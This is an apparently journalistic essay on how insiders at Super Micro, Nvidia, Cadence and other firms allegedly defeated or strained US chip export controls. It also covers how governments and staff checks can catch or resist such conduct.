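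For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. Before a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China. The Super Micro compliance employee who was supposed to inspect them was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units.

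In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came for an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the servers were where the company had declared them. Sun allegedly set up some of the same dummies, gave a false name, and said he worked for Company-1's law firm.

| Check | What it should have established | Who allegedly interfered |
|---|---|---|
| End-user documents | Company-1 would use the servers itself | Liaw, Chang, Sun and Company-1's executives |
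| Compliance holds | Doubts were settled before shipment | Liaw and Chang |
| Audit of late 2024 | Company-1 had the servers and room to run them | Chang |
| Audit of August 2025 | The servers were in the warehouses | Chang and Sun |
| Commerce Department visit, December 2025 | The servers were in the warehouses | Sun and another broker |

Chang was allegedly involved in four of these five checks. The Commerce officer did not work for Super Micro, and Chang could not choose the officer, but the officer still inspected boxes that Sun had prepared and questioned Sun. A second inspector adds little if both get their evidence from the same person.

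Suppose each check misses a diversion half the time. Five independent checks would all miss it in 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent, of cases. Now suppose an insider can defeat every check at once in 2 per cent of cases. The chance that the diversion gets through becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5^5, or about 5 per cent. Doubling the number of checks to ten lowers it only to 2.1 per cent, and adding more checks of the same kind can never bring it below 2 per cent. To get below that, the company would have to make sure that no one person had access to all the checks.

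In March 2026 Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, told stakeholders that the company appeared to be a victim of schemes that had deceived its compliance team and federal authorities (Supermicro (2026)). This fits the indictment, which describes dummies staged for the company's own auditors. But the compliance team was suspicious enough to stop shipments before anyone built a dummy. Its suspicion would have had more effect if the people responsible for the sales had been unable to lift a hold or influence the choice of auditor.

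### A guilty plea and two internal reviews

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts under an agreement with prosecutors. The Indian Express lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction charge was not among those announced in March. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, says the court will sentence him in September 2027. Neither side has disclosed whether he will cooperate. The plea makes the prosecutors' general account more credible, but it is not proof against Liaw.

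Liaw's trial has moved from 2 November 2026 to March 2027, according to MLex's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* and Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. In June, Liaw's lawyer told the court that a federal grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro, and argued that the documents might help the defence. Tom's Hardware still gave the November date when it covered Sun's plea, although it was out of date by then.

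Super Micro's independent directors finished their own investigation in August. According to Supermicro (2026), they found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, and they concluded that compliance staff had acted in good faith. The company took action against several employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them.

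The findings are narrower than they sound. Liaw had left, so he was not "current" management. The investigation did not find that the company "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties, but the indictment alleges indirect sales through a company that looked legitimate. The dismissals suggest that the problem, whatever it was, involved more people than the three men charged.

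In an earlier review, in 2024, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get round export controls. According to Gerut, court records indicate that the alleged scheme was already under way by then. If 5 per cent of a company's transactions were diversions, even a reviewer who could recognise every diversion would find none in a random sample of 11 transactions 57 per cent of the time.

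### Sales staff who inspected their own sale

A separate case in Taiwan involves more junior people. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026, including one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two employees of Super Micro's. Eight are charged over the export of servers, and the ninth over money allegedly taken from a distributor.

According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), the two companies required buyers of these servers, which contained Nvidia's B300 chips, to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the end user and agree not to resell. For an order of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to inspect the site.

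A Taiwanese reseller ordered 130, supposedly for a rented data centre in Taiwan. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them, but the Nvidia manager told his employer that the required verification was complete. One of the Super Micro sales managers allegedly let the other know that he was aware of the illegal sale, and agreed to split the proceeds.

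Comparing a site's power supply with the size of the order is among the better checks available. If the charges in this case are right, the check gave the correct result, but the people who knew the result hid it. The companies had relied partly on sales staff to do the inspection, and their pay probably depended on the sale going through.

Customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped 56 of the 130 servers, which were intended for a company in Japan. The other 74 reached Chinese buyers, mostly through Indonesia. A customs officer knows much less about AI servers than an Nvidia manager, but earns nothing when a server leaves the country.

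The defendants are charged with forgery and breach of trust, which means abusing a position in a way that harms an employer. Prosecutors chose these charges because breaking American chip controls is not itself a crime in Taiwan, AFP (2026) reports. They asked for sentences of up to five years for seven of the accused. A breach-of-trust charge works when employees betray their company, but it would be hard to bring if the company had also wanted the sale. Nvidia has promised to help the Taiwanese authorities resolve the allegations, PBS reports.

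Singapore's home affairs ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it had been investigating several companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, including Super Micro, a server maker, and Megaspeed, a cloud company. According to Mint, the ministry complained that Super Micro had provided only limited cooperation and said that Singapore had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and that Megaspeed had never been its customer.

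Information has also been slow to pass from the United States to Singapore. In April, after the American indictment, a member of Singapore's parliament asked whether any Singapore entity was involved. The Ministry of Home Affairs replied in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) that the United States had not approached the government to share such information. Singapore has also charged several people with fraud for allegedly hiding the real users of servers from Dell and Super Micro, the Taipei Times (2026) reported in July. In such a case, the seller's records help prove what the buyer told it. If the seller is slow to hand them over, it can be hard to tell an insider from an honest employee whom the buyer fooled.

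### What Cadence's staff in China kept from their colleagues

The Super Micro indictment alleges that senior people overcame a compliance team that had become suspicious. At Cadence, a chip-design software company, employees in China kept the compliance team from becoming suspicious at all. Cadence pleaded guilty, so this evidence is firmer than the untested allegations against Liaw.

Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew that the customer called Central South CAD Center was a Chinese military university on the Entity List. According to the Justice Department's account of the plea, they hid this from colleagues elsewhere, including export compliance staff. In May 2015, about three months after the university was listed, the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to use the customer's cover name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, saying the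 subject was too sensitive.

The instruction was most likely meant to keep the name from colleagues who did not read Chinese. Everyone who needed the name to serve the customer could still read it, but a search of company email for the English name would have missed relevant messages. The employees only had to control what headquarters learned about one customer. They did not need dummy servers or the authority to lift a hold, because no hold existed.

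With more than one export control officer, Cadence might have noticed the signs that nobody had thought to pass on. Extra officers would have helped less against a sales head who was telling people what to leave out, unless some of the officers worked in China, read Chinese and reported to someone other than him.

The employees' exact motives are not public, and they may have gained only ordinary sales credit. That possibility is rather worrying, because a buyer does not have to bribe employees if the company's sales targets already reward the same conduct.

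### Know-how that leaves with a person

Servers and software have to reach the forbidden user, which gives somebody a chance to stop them. Know-how can leave in an engineer's memory.

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. One had left TSMC for the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment. He allegedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for confidential information and photographed it, so that his new employer could improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's business. Prosecutors sought prison terms of 14, nine and seven years under laws including Taiwan's National Security Act. In December they charged the Tokyo Electron unit with failing to do enough to prevent the theft. Tokyo Electron had dismissed the employee and said it had found no evidence that the information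 had reached outsiders.

The case shows how well a fab can watch its own engineers, although it did not involve evading American controls on China, since the alleged beneficiary was a Japanese supplier that TSMC already worked with. TSMC's own routine monitoring detected unusual access to files, whereas it took an outside laboratory to expose the Sophgo diversion. A foundry has strong commercial reasons to guard its process but earns money from a forbidden customer's order.

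Enforcement is harder when engineers take only what they remember. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. ASML is the only company that sells these machines, and export controls bar their sale to China. According to Reuters, recruiters offered signing bonuses of roughly $400,000 to $700,000, and some recruits worked under false names. The prototype could generate the necessary light but had not made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

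If the report is right, the rule on shipments worked as intended, but China still got part of what the rule was meant to deny it. No ASML employee had to falsify a customs form, because an engineer with ten years' experience in light sources could resign and start work in Shenzhen.

Export law covers some of this conduct. American rules treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, and BIS can require Americans to get a licence before supporting an advanced Chinese fab. European courts can also punish the theft of files. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing chip information to Russia. But these rules work best when there is a document to trace or a suspect the authorities can reach. It is hard to prove whether an engineer's decisions in a new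 job came from a former employer's secrets or from general experience, and a Dutch court has little power over someone living in China.

The loss of know-how is also permanent, whereas BIS can stop the next shipment of servers, and those already in China will age and break down. An engineer can teach 20 others, who will keep that knowledge after a licence expires. This would not show up in a count of diverted chips until a Chinese fab began making chips that it could not have made before.

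One engineer, though, understands only part of a lithography machine, which depends on thousands of suppliers. Knowledge of TSMC's 2-nanometre process loses much of its value once TSMC moves to the next one. Recruitment therefore probably shortens the delay that controls impose but does not eliminate it, and a delay of several years can still be worthwhile.

### How rare are they?

Companies tend to present insiders who break the rules as exceptions. When prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, Super Micro said the alleged conduct broke its policies and controls, and Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective", according to AP. Both statements could be true of most employees, since Super Micro has thousands of staff and American and Taiwanese prosecutors have together charged only four of them and a contractor.

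Large schemes should be rare because they need so many people, any of whom might talk. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers to stage the August 2025 audit, along with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. Yet the Commerce officer allegedly saw some of the same dummies in December, so involving that many people did not stop the scheme in those four months. Most of the workers may not have known what the boxes were for.

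Prosecutions cannot show how common these insiders are, because nobody knows what share of them prosecutors find. There are about three public cases of insiders working to further a chip-related sale, counting Super Micro, Keelung and Cadence. If prosecutors find half of all such schemes, that suggests about six in total. If they find one in 20, it suggests about 60.

Past charging decisions make the count even less reliable. A lawyer's comment on Mondaq describes the Liaw indictment as a break with BIS's tradition of ending criminal cases with company settlements and monitorships rather than arrests of executives. The Cadence case ended with the company pleading guilty, so a list of convicted employees would leave it out. The lack of individual defendants in earlier years may reflect prosecutors' choices more than employees' conduct.

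Super Micro's history is another reason to be careful about the word "exception". In 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, some of it through a distributor in Dubai. BIS said at the time that the company's senior director of strategic sales knew, or had reason to know, about the embargo. None of the founders faced charges, and one earlier case does not prove anything about the present one. But it suggests that the risk differs between companies, so an industry-wide average could hide a few where it is much higher.

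A random sample of sales would give a better estimate of how often insiders are involved than criminal cases do. If BIS chose 300 large sales at random, investigated each thoroughly and found no insider, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of large sales involved one. Criminal cases begin with a tip, a suspicious shipment or a careless message, so they underrepresent the most careful insiders, who leave the fewest such clues.

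Even a low rate would not be very reassuring, because the damage depends on what each insider can approve, and a single dishonest sales manager who handles the largest account could cause a serious leak. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is more than eight times the $300 million that prosecutors attribute to Greg Lui, who allegedly had to deceive the manufacturers from outside. At an illustrative $350,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion buys about 57,000 chips, or 75 times the number that the remote-access rule lets a restricted company rent from one data centre without a licence.

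## When employers or governments pull staff in different directions

Super Micro's compliance staff allegedly faced colleagues who were breaking the law, but managers can overrule an employee even when no one is breaking the law, because they decide which customers the company keeps. A second government may also order the same employee to do the opposite of what the first one wants. If the employee reports the problem to the regulator, the investigators there can be overruled by their own superiors.

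Only refused customers complain, so most of the pressure on staff is to release goods. Suppose an analyst places a justified hold on an order, and any of three more senior managers can release the goods. If each manager would independently uphold the hold 90 per cent of the time and the customer complains to all three, the hold stays in place about 73 per cent of the time (0.9^3).

### Megaspeed and the "no sell" list

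Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. It had bought more than $4.8 billion worth since June 2024, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Alibaba was its main customer and financial backer, according to Swanson in *The most glaring contradiction in Jensen Huang's testimony*. Nvidia's own sales team appears to have introduced Alibaba in 2022 to Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed and is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

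Renting chips to Chinese customers from a data centre abroad was generally lawful until the remote-access rule of November 2026. Investigators suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China. Megaspeed denies this, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. According to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang.

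Jensen Huang later testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, made the "no sell" entry, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a supplier can do this before the government has listed anybody. So far the third condition seems to hold, because a senior lawyer had the power to cut off a customer worth billions and used it within weeks of the government's request.

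When the New York Times revealed the inquiry in October 2025, Nvidia told the paper that it had fully vetted Megaspeed, visited its sites several times and confirmed that the company was not diverting chips. In mid-November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the American government whether it needed to stop doing business with Megaspeed, and that the answer was no. The question was odd because Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list five months earlier.

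That same month, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors, then Nvidia's most advanced, worth about $787 million. The figures come from Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian trade records, which The Business Times carried as *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Around August 2026, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had dropped Megaspeed because of bad publicity, but that publicity only began in October 2025.

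There may be an innocent explanation. Nvidia's chips reached Megaspeed through hardware partners, so servers ordered before June could have arrived in November. Or a partner may not have applied Nvidia's list, in which case Teter controlled Nvidia's orders but not the shipments.

Nvidia's count of the chips also had gaps. Its staff visited 12 facilities in three countries and sent BIS the results, but they counted 50,000 fewer chips than the trade records listed. Two of the eight data-centre operators on Nvidia's list said they had none of Megaspeed's hardware. Nvidia later said it had found the missing machines after checking more warehouses, but would not say how many. Chips in a warehouse don't prove smuggling, but an Nvidia analyst who doubted the count would have had to contradict Huang, who said in a November 2025 interview that the company had found "no diversion".

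### The letter that would have settled it

BIS could have sent Nvidia and the server makers an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for anything they supplied to Megaspeed. The two departments mention no such letter in their timeline. According to The Business Times, BIS declined to restrict Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed even though senior people in the administration had called for restrictions.

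Investigators sometimes leave a suspect's supplies alone to avoid alerting the suspect. That reason was weak after June 2025, when agents had interviewed Alice Huang, and weaker after October, when newspapers were reporting on the inquiry.

The lack of a letter would have mattered most to staff at Nvidia's partners. An order manager who wanted to stop a Megaspeed shipment had only a suspicion, which a sales director could dismiss. A letter would have made stopping the shipment a legal duty.

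### Investigators with superiors

In August 2025 Teter wrote directly to the Commerce investigators and asked one of them for a meeting. He told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had said he could contact them. The investigators declined and forwarded the email to Kessler, who told them to continue according to the rules. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports that there is no evidence Kessler ordered them to share information or change their findings.

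Bloomberg's anonymous sources say Teter also called Kessler to ask whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's police questioning Alice Huang and stopping her from leaving the country. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send every request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, a rule that applied to no other company. They also had orders not to mention Megaspeed in external communications. It is unclear whether Teter asked for any such restrictions.

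In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. Prosecutors often take over when an export case becomes criminal, but BIS could also have pursued administrative measures, such as restricting Megaspeed's access to American technology. Bloomberg's sources say BIS had enough evidence to move forward and has made no progress since.

BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and request guidance. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia interfered in the US Megaspeed investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, but the order of events does not prove that it did.

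The disagreement reached the cabinet. On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months and that Commerce had not, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action*. It is not obvious how Commerce alone could hold the listing back, since the committee that decides on the Entity List needs only a majority to add a company, though Commerce does chair that committee.

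BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called the listing of its Singaporean subsidiary, one of the seven companies, a mistake.

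Chris McGuire, a former White House official, objected that BIS had left the foreign direct product rule out of the listing, so foreign-made chips might still reach Megaspeed. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* reports that he considers the listing largely ineffective without the rule. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, so the omission would have mattered a great deal a month earlier. But four days before the listing, suppliers began to need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, where all seven companies are.

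Regulators can also have commercial interests. Senator Maria Cantwell argued in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the 25 per cent fee the government collects on certain Nvidia sales to China gives it a reason to approve them. She also asked about a reported $1.2 billion Nvidia stake held by Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm that Lutnick's sons now run, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*. She did not show that the fee or the stake had affected a decision.

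Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If they are right, a licensing officer who doubted an application was in much the same position as a compliance analyst who doubts an order.

### Huang's return and the new committee

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging a personal relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board and Congress are both examining what the relationship meant for national security. China denies that she was a spy. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche has said investigators have reached no conclusion.

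The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, before an independent panel finished its work. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny*, the board acted under pressure from President Trump. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang told senators Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board.

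On 1 December members of two House committees questioned Huang for more than 11 hours behind closed doors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said afterwards that he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. In October he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "counted every one". Republican members said he repeatedly named Teter as the person responsible. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Teter appeared the next day and, according to lawmakers, contradicted Huang. The committees had not yet released a transcript, so these accounts come from his critics.

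Huang testified in public on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them to China or would do so. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. But a company can "know" of diversion in the legal sense without believing it is happening, so Nvidia could be liable even if Huang was telling the truth.

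Nvidia has changed who its compliance staff answer to. During Huang's absence, the board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson. According to Nvidia, the national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily work. The committee meets at least quarterly and will hire outside experts. A new chief compliance officer will also report to the board, but Huang will supervise the post.

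This gives compliance staff someone above the chief executive to appeal to, perhaps for the first time. But a team with two superiors needs to know whose decision prevails, and a quarterly meeting comes too late for a server order that ships within days. The announcement includes no rule that puts an order on hold until the committee decides. Compliance officers might also hesitate to appeal to directors who brought Huang back before their own inquiry had ended.

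The Senate Banking Committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have promised more hearings, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang heads to Congress* (2026).

### Two chains of command at Nexperia

American officials disagreed with one another over Megaspeed, but Nvidia's lawyers worked under only one legal system. In October 2025, employees at a chip plant in Dongguan, in southern China, received orders under two legal systems.

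The plant belongs to Nexperia, a company based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen that makes simple chips, which carmakers buy in very large numbers. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company, which would have covered Nexperia. (BIS has since suspended that rule.) Dutch court papers show that American officials had already told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, would probably have to leave if the company wanted an exemption.

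On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block decisions at Nexperia, saying he feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70 per cent of its chips. A week after the minister's order, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, denied wrongdoing and blamed geopolitical bias.

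Later that month the Chinese unit told its employees to follow local management and said they could refuse outside instructions unless its own legal representative had approved them. It also pointed out that it paid their wages. An engineer in Dongguan who preferred to obey the head office in Nijmegen would have been defying local managers who had the Chinese government's support.

Headquarters still controlled the supply of wafers from Europe, and in late October it stopped sending them to Dongguan. This could slow production at the plant, but it couldn't force the staff there to follow headquarters' orders. Headquarters also told customers that it could no longer vouch for chips packaged at the plant. The minister suspended his order in November 2025, but the court did not reinstate Zhang, and in February 2026 it ordered a full investigation.

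Governments that supervise a plant through its corporate owner therefore depend on what the owner can withhold. An advanced fab needs much more outside support than a packaging line does, so TSMC would have more leverage over its Nanjing fab than Nexperia had over its Dongguan packaging plant. But withholding that support only shuts the plant down. If the US government wanted to know where a batch of wafers had gone, it would need staff in Nanjing to check and report truthfully.

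The Nexperia case may also make the risk look greater than it is. Nexperia's local managers sided with the company's Chinese shareholder, whereas managers in Nanjing who broke with TSMC would be acting against their plant's owner. They would probably do so only if Beijing gave them little choice.

Chinese law can create this conflict even without a dispute over ownership. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids people and companies to help carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory, and it lets the injured party sue. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that anyone applying the American guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking Chinese law. An account manager in Shanghai who turns away a customer because of an American rule therefore takes a legal risk. Some probably give a commercial reason instead, so an American auditor can't tell from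 the file why the sale stopped.

### Nayara and the cost of being careful

Staff can also cut off a customer that the law may allow them to serve. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a 49 per cent stake. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts.

Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences, that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European rules. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had to rule on the dispute.

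Whether this was over-compliance depends on details that are not public. European sanctions bind European companies, European citizens and business done at least partly in Europe. If a Microsoft subsidiary in Ireland supplied the service or engineers there ran it, the company's lawyers had reason to worry. Microsoft restored the service quickly, which suggests that the lawyers found a way to continue or that the first decision went further than the sanctions required.

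Providers have a financial incentive to cut off a customer that sanctions might cover. Suppose a subscription earns a provider $1 million and a sanctions violation would cost it $50 million. Cutting the customer off is cheaper whenever the provider's lawyers see more than a 2 per cent chance that the law requires it. If the lawyers are wrong, the provider bears almost none of the harm. Staff at Nayara, which has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, could not use their normal email for more than a week.

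When a customer buys billions of dollars of chips, the profit lost by refusing it may exceed the likely penalty for serving it. So a company that follows its financial interest will tend to be too strict with small customers and too lenient with large ones. Nayara and Megaspeed both fit this pattern, though two cases cannot prove that it is general.

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Two months after the Nayara episode, Microsoft cut off part of a government's service, this time because of its own terms of use. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

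In May, after an earlier review of its Israeli military work, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the article, it hired a law firm for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms do not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

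Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not read the customer's content. The records supported parts of the article, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had presumably held much of this information in May, but the journalists told it what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian for reporting things that Microsoft could not have seen itself.

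Employees also played a part, though it is hard to say how large. The articles drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company. A group of current and former employees had been demanding an end to the military contracts since 2024. Microsoft fired several of them over protests, including some who occupied Smith's office in August. The protests alone had not changed the policy in more than a year, but the article led to a new review within ten days.

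The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's refusal caused the unit some delay and trouble but probably did not end the surveillance.

### Should staff be free to refuse?

Microsoft's protesters claimed the right to refuse instructions from above, which export enforcement has so far treated mainly as a problem. Refusal can help a chip rule, as when an order manager won't release servers to a suspicious buyer, or defeat it, as when an engineer won't cut off a forbidden customer.

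Opponents of a general right to refuse argue first that employees are not accountable to voters, who can replace at least some of the legislators and officials who made the rule. If each employee applies a personal standard, the same customer may get service one day and lose it the next. Some employees will also refuse for bad reasons, such as sympathy with a foreign government or dislike of a customer's nationality.

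The case for staff refusing some orders is that a government could abuse its control over computing power. Officials could tell staff to suspend the cloud account of a newspaper or an opposition party, or to let a favoured company's shipments through. Such abuses normally need many people's cooperation, and if enough of them refuse, the order fails or at least becomes public. Making staff perfectly obedient would remove this check.

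The disagreement depends on a few quantities. Let *s* be the share of instructions that are abusive, *a* the chance that an employee refuses an abusive one, and *b* the chance that the employee refuses a lawful one. If an abusive instruction does harm *H* when staff carry it out, and refusing a lawful one costs *C*, freedom to refuse does more good than harm when:

*s* × *a* × *H* > (1 − *s*) × *b* × *C*

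Suppose 1 per cent of instructions are abusive, and staff refuse half of those but only 1 per cent of the lawful ones. Letting staff refuse is worthwhile if an abuse does about twice as much harm as a failure to enforce. If staff cannot tell abusive instructions from lawful ones and refuse both equally often, an abuse would have to do 99 times as much harm for this to be worthwhile.

People who want obedient staff must therefore assume that abuse is rare or mild, that staff are poor at recognising it, or that courts and legislatures will correct it in time. The Delhi court gave Nayara a way to fight back within days, but Congress didn't begin asking hard questions about Megaspeed until more than a year after the inspection.

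Those who want staff to be able to refuse instructions must assume that employees judge fairly well on partial information and that managers cannot simply find someone more willing. If any one of 20 engineers could carry out an instruction, and each would independently refuse it with a probability of 50 per cent, the chance that all 20 refuse is about one in a million. Refusal is much more effective when the job needs several people, or when the person refusing also tells someone outside. Rewards for whistleblowers would encourage such reports, but a report made after the chips have shipped does not recover them.

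The Commerce investigators' decision to turn down Teter's meeting is a small example of a refusal that both sides could accept. They believed their superior had permitted the contact, but they declined because it might compromise the case, and told him so in writing. Kessler did not overrule them. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, the same investigators soon needed his approval to ask Nvidia a question.

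## How a government finds out whether staff did their job

BIS learns about company staff mostly from paperwork those staff wrote. To judge their work, it needs evidence from another source, usually an officer's visit to the buyer, an intelligence agency, a laboratory, or people's private messages.

### Records and disclosures

Exporters generally have to keep their records for five years and hand them over if BIS asks. These records show what staff asked a customer and what the customer answered. An analyst who spent two days tracing the customer's owners may leave the same completed form as one who copied the customer's own description.

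BIS could pick some of these files and redo the checks. But according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS had no programme for assessing whether companies' internal controls worked, so the Commerce Department's inspector general, who audits BIS, repeated an earlier recommendation on this point.

Customs data are harder for a seller's staff to influence. Bloomberg's reporters used them to question Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips. BIS would have struggled to do similar work in 2023, even with US trade data. Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023), in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, reported that incompatible computer systems and mismatched product categories kept BIS analysts from using those data to see where controlled goods were going.

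Companies also report themselves in return for lower penalties, as GlobalFoundries did. Voluntary disclosure gives BIS cases it would probably never find otherwise, such as a wrong entry in a database. But most companies that come forward made a mistake and then looked for it. If disclosures double in a year, BIS cannot easily tell whether staff broke more rules or became more honest.

### Visiting the buyer

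End-use checks are the most direct test of the paperwork. BIS makes some visits before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and others after shipment, to see whether the product arrived and is still there.

American officers need the host government's consent to enter a foreign warehouse. In China they have to arrange visits through the commerce ministry, whose officials normally come along, so the company knows about the visit in advance. Under an October 2022 BIS policy, a company whose government blocks a check for 60 days can go on the Unverified List, a register of firms whose legitimacy BIS cannot confirm. After another 60 days it can go on the Entity List. This gives governments a reason to agree, but a company with something to hide can still get two months to prepare.

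An officer who visits the site can count the machines, compare their serial numbers with the seller's records and switch some of them on. Counting closed boxes proves much less, and prosecutors say dummy servers misled a Commerce officer in the Super Micro case. The officer can't see who uses the chips over the network unless the operator shares its access logs, and can't know whether the machines will be moved after the visit.

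Checks in China have become more important since BIS began licensing H200 sales there. Licences reportedly allow up to 75,000 chips per customer (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). Schneider and colleagues noted that BIS had only two enforcement staff working in China in 2023. Even a complete count of the chips would leave out much of what BIS wants to know because, as Tang and Tran point out, China's policy of combining civilian and military research blurs the line between permitted and forbidden uses.

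In June 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. The audit covered whether BIS made its post-shipment visits on time and whether it held potential violators to account. Salehi (2026) reports that BIS accepted the recommendations. A month earlier, the office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) had found that BIS also needed to strengthen its checks for goods that might reach Russia and Belarus. Both audits cover controlled goods in general, and the inspector general opened an evaluation of AI chip oversight only on 20 November 2026.

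### Spies, laboratories and prosecutors

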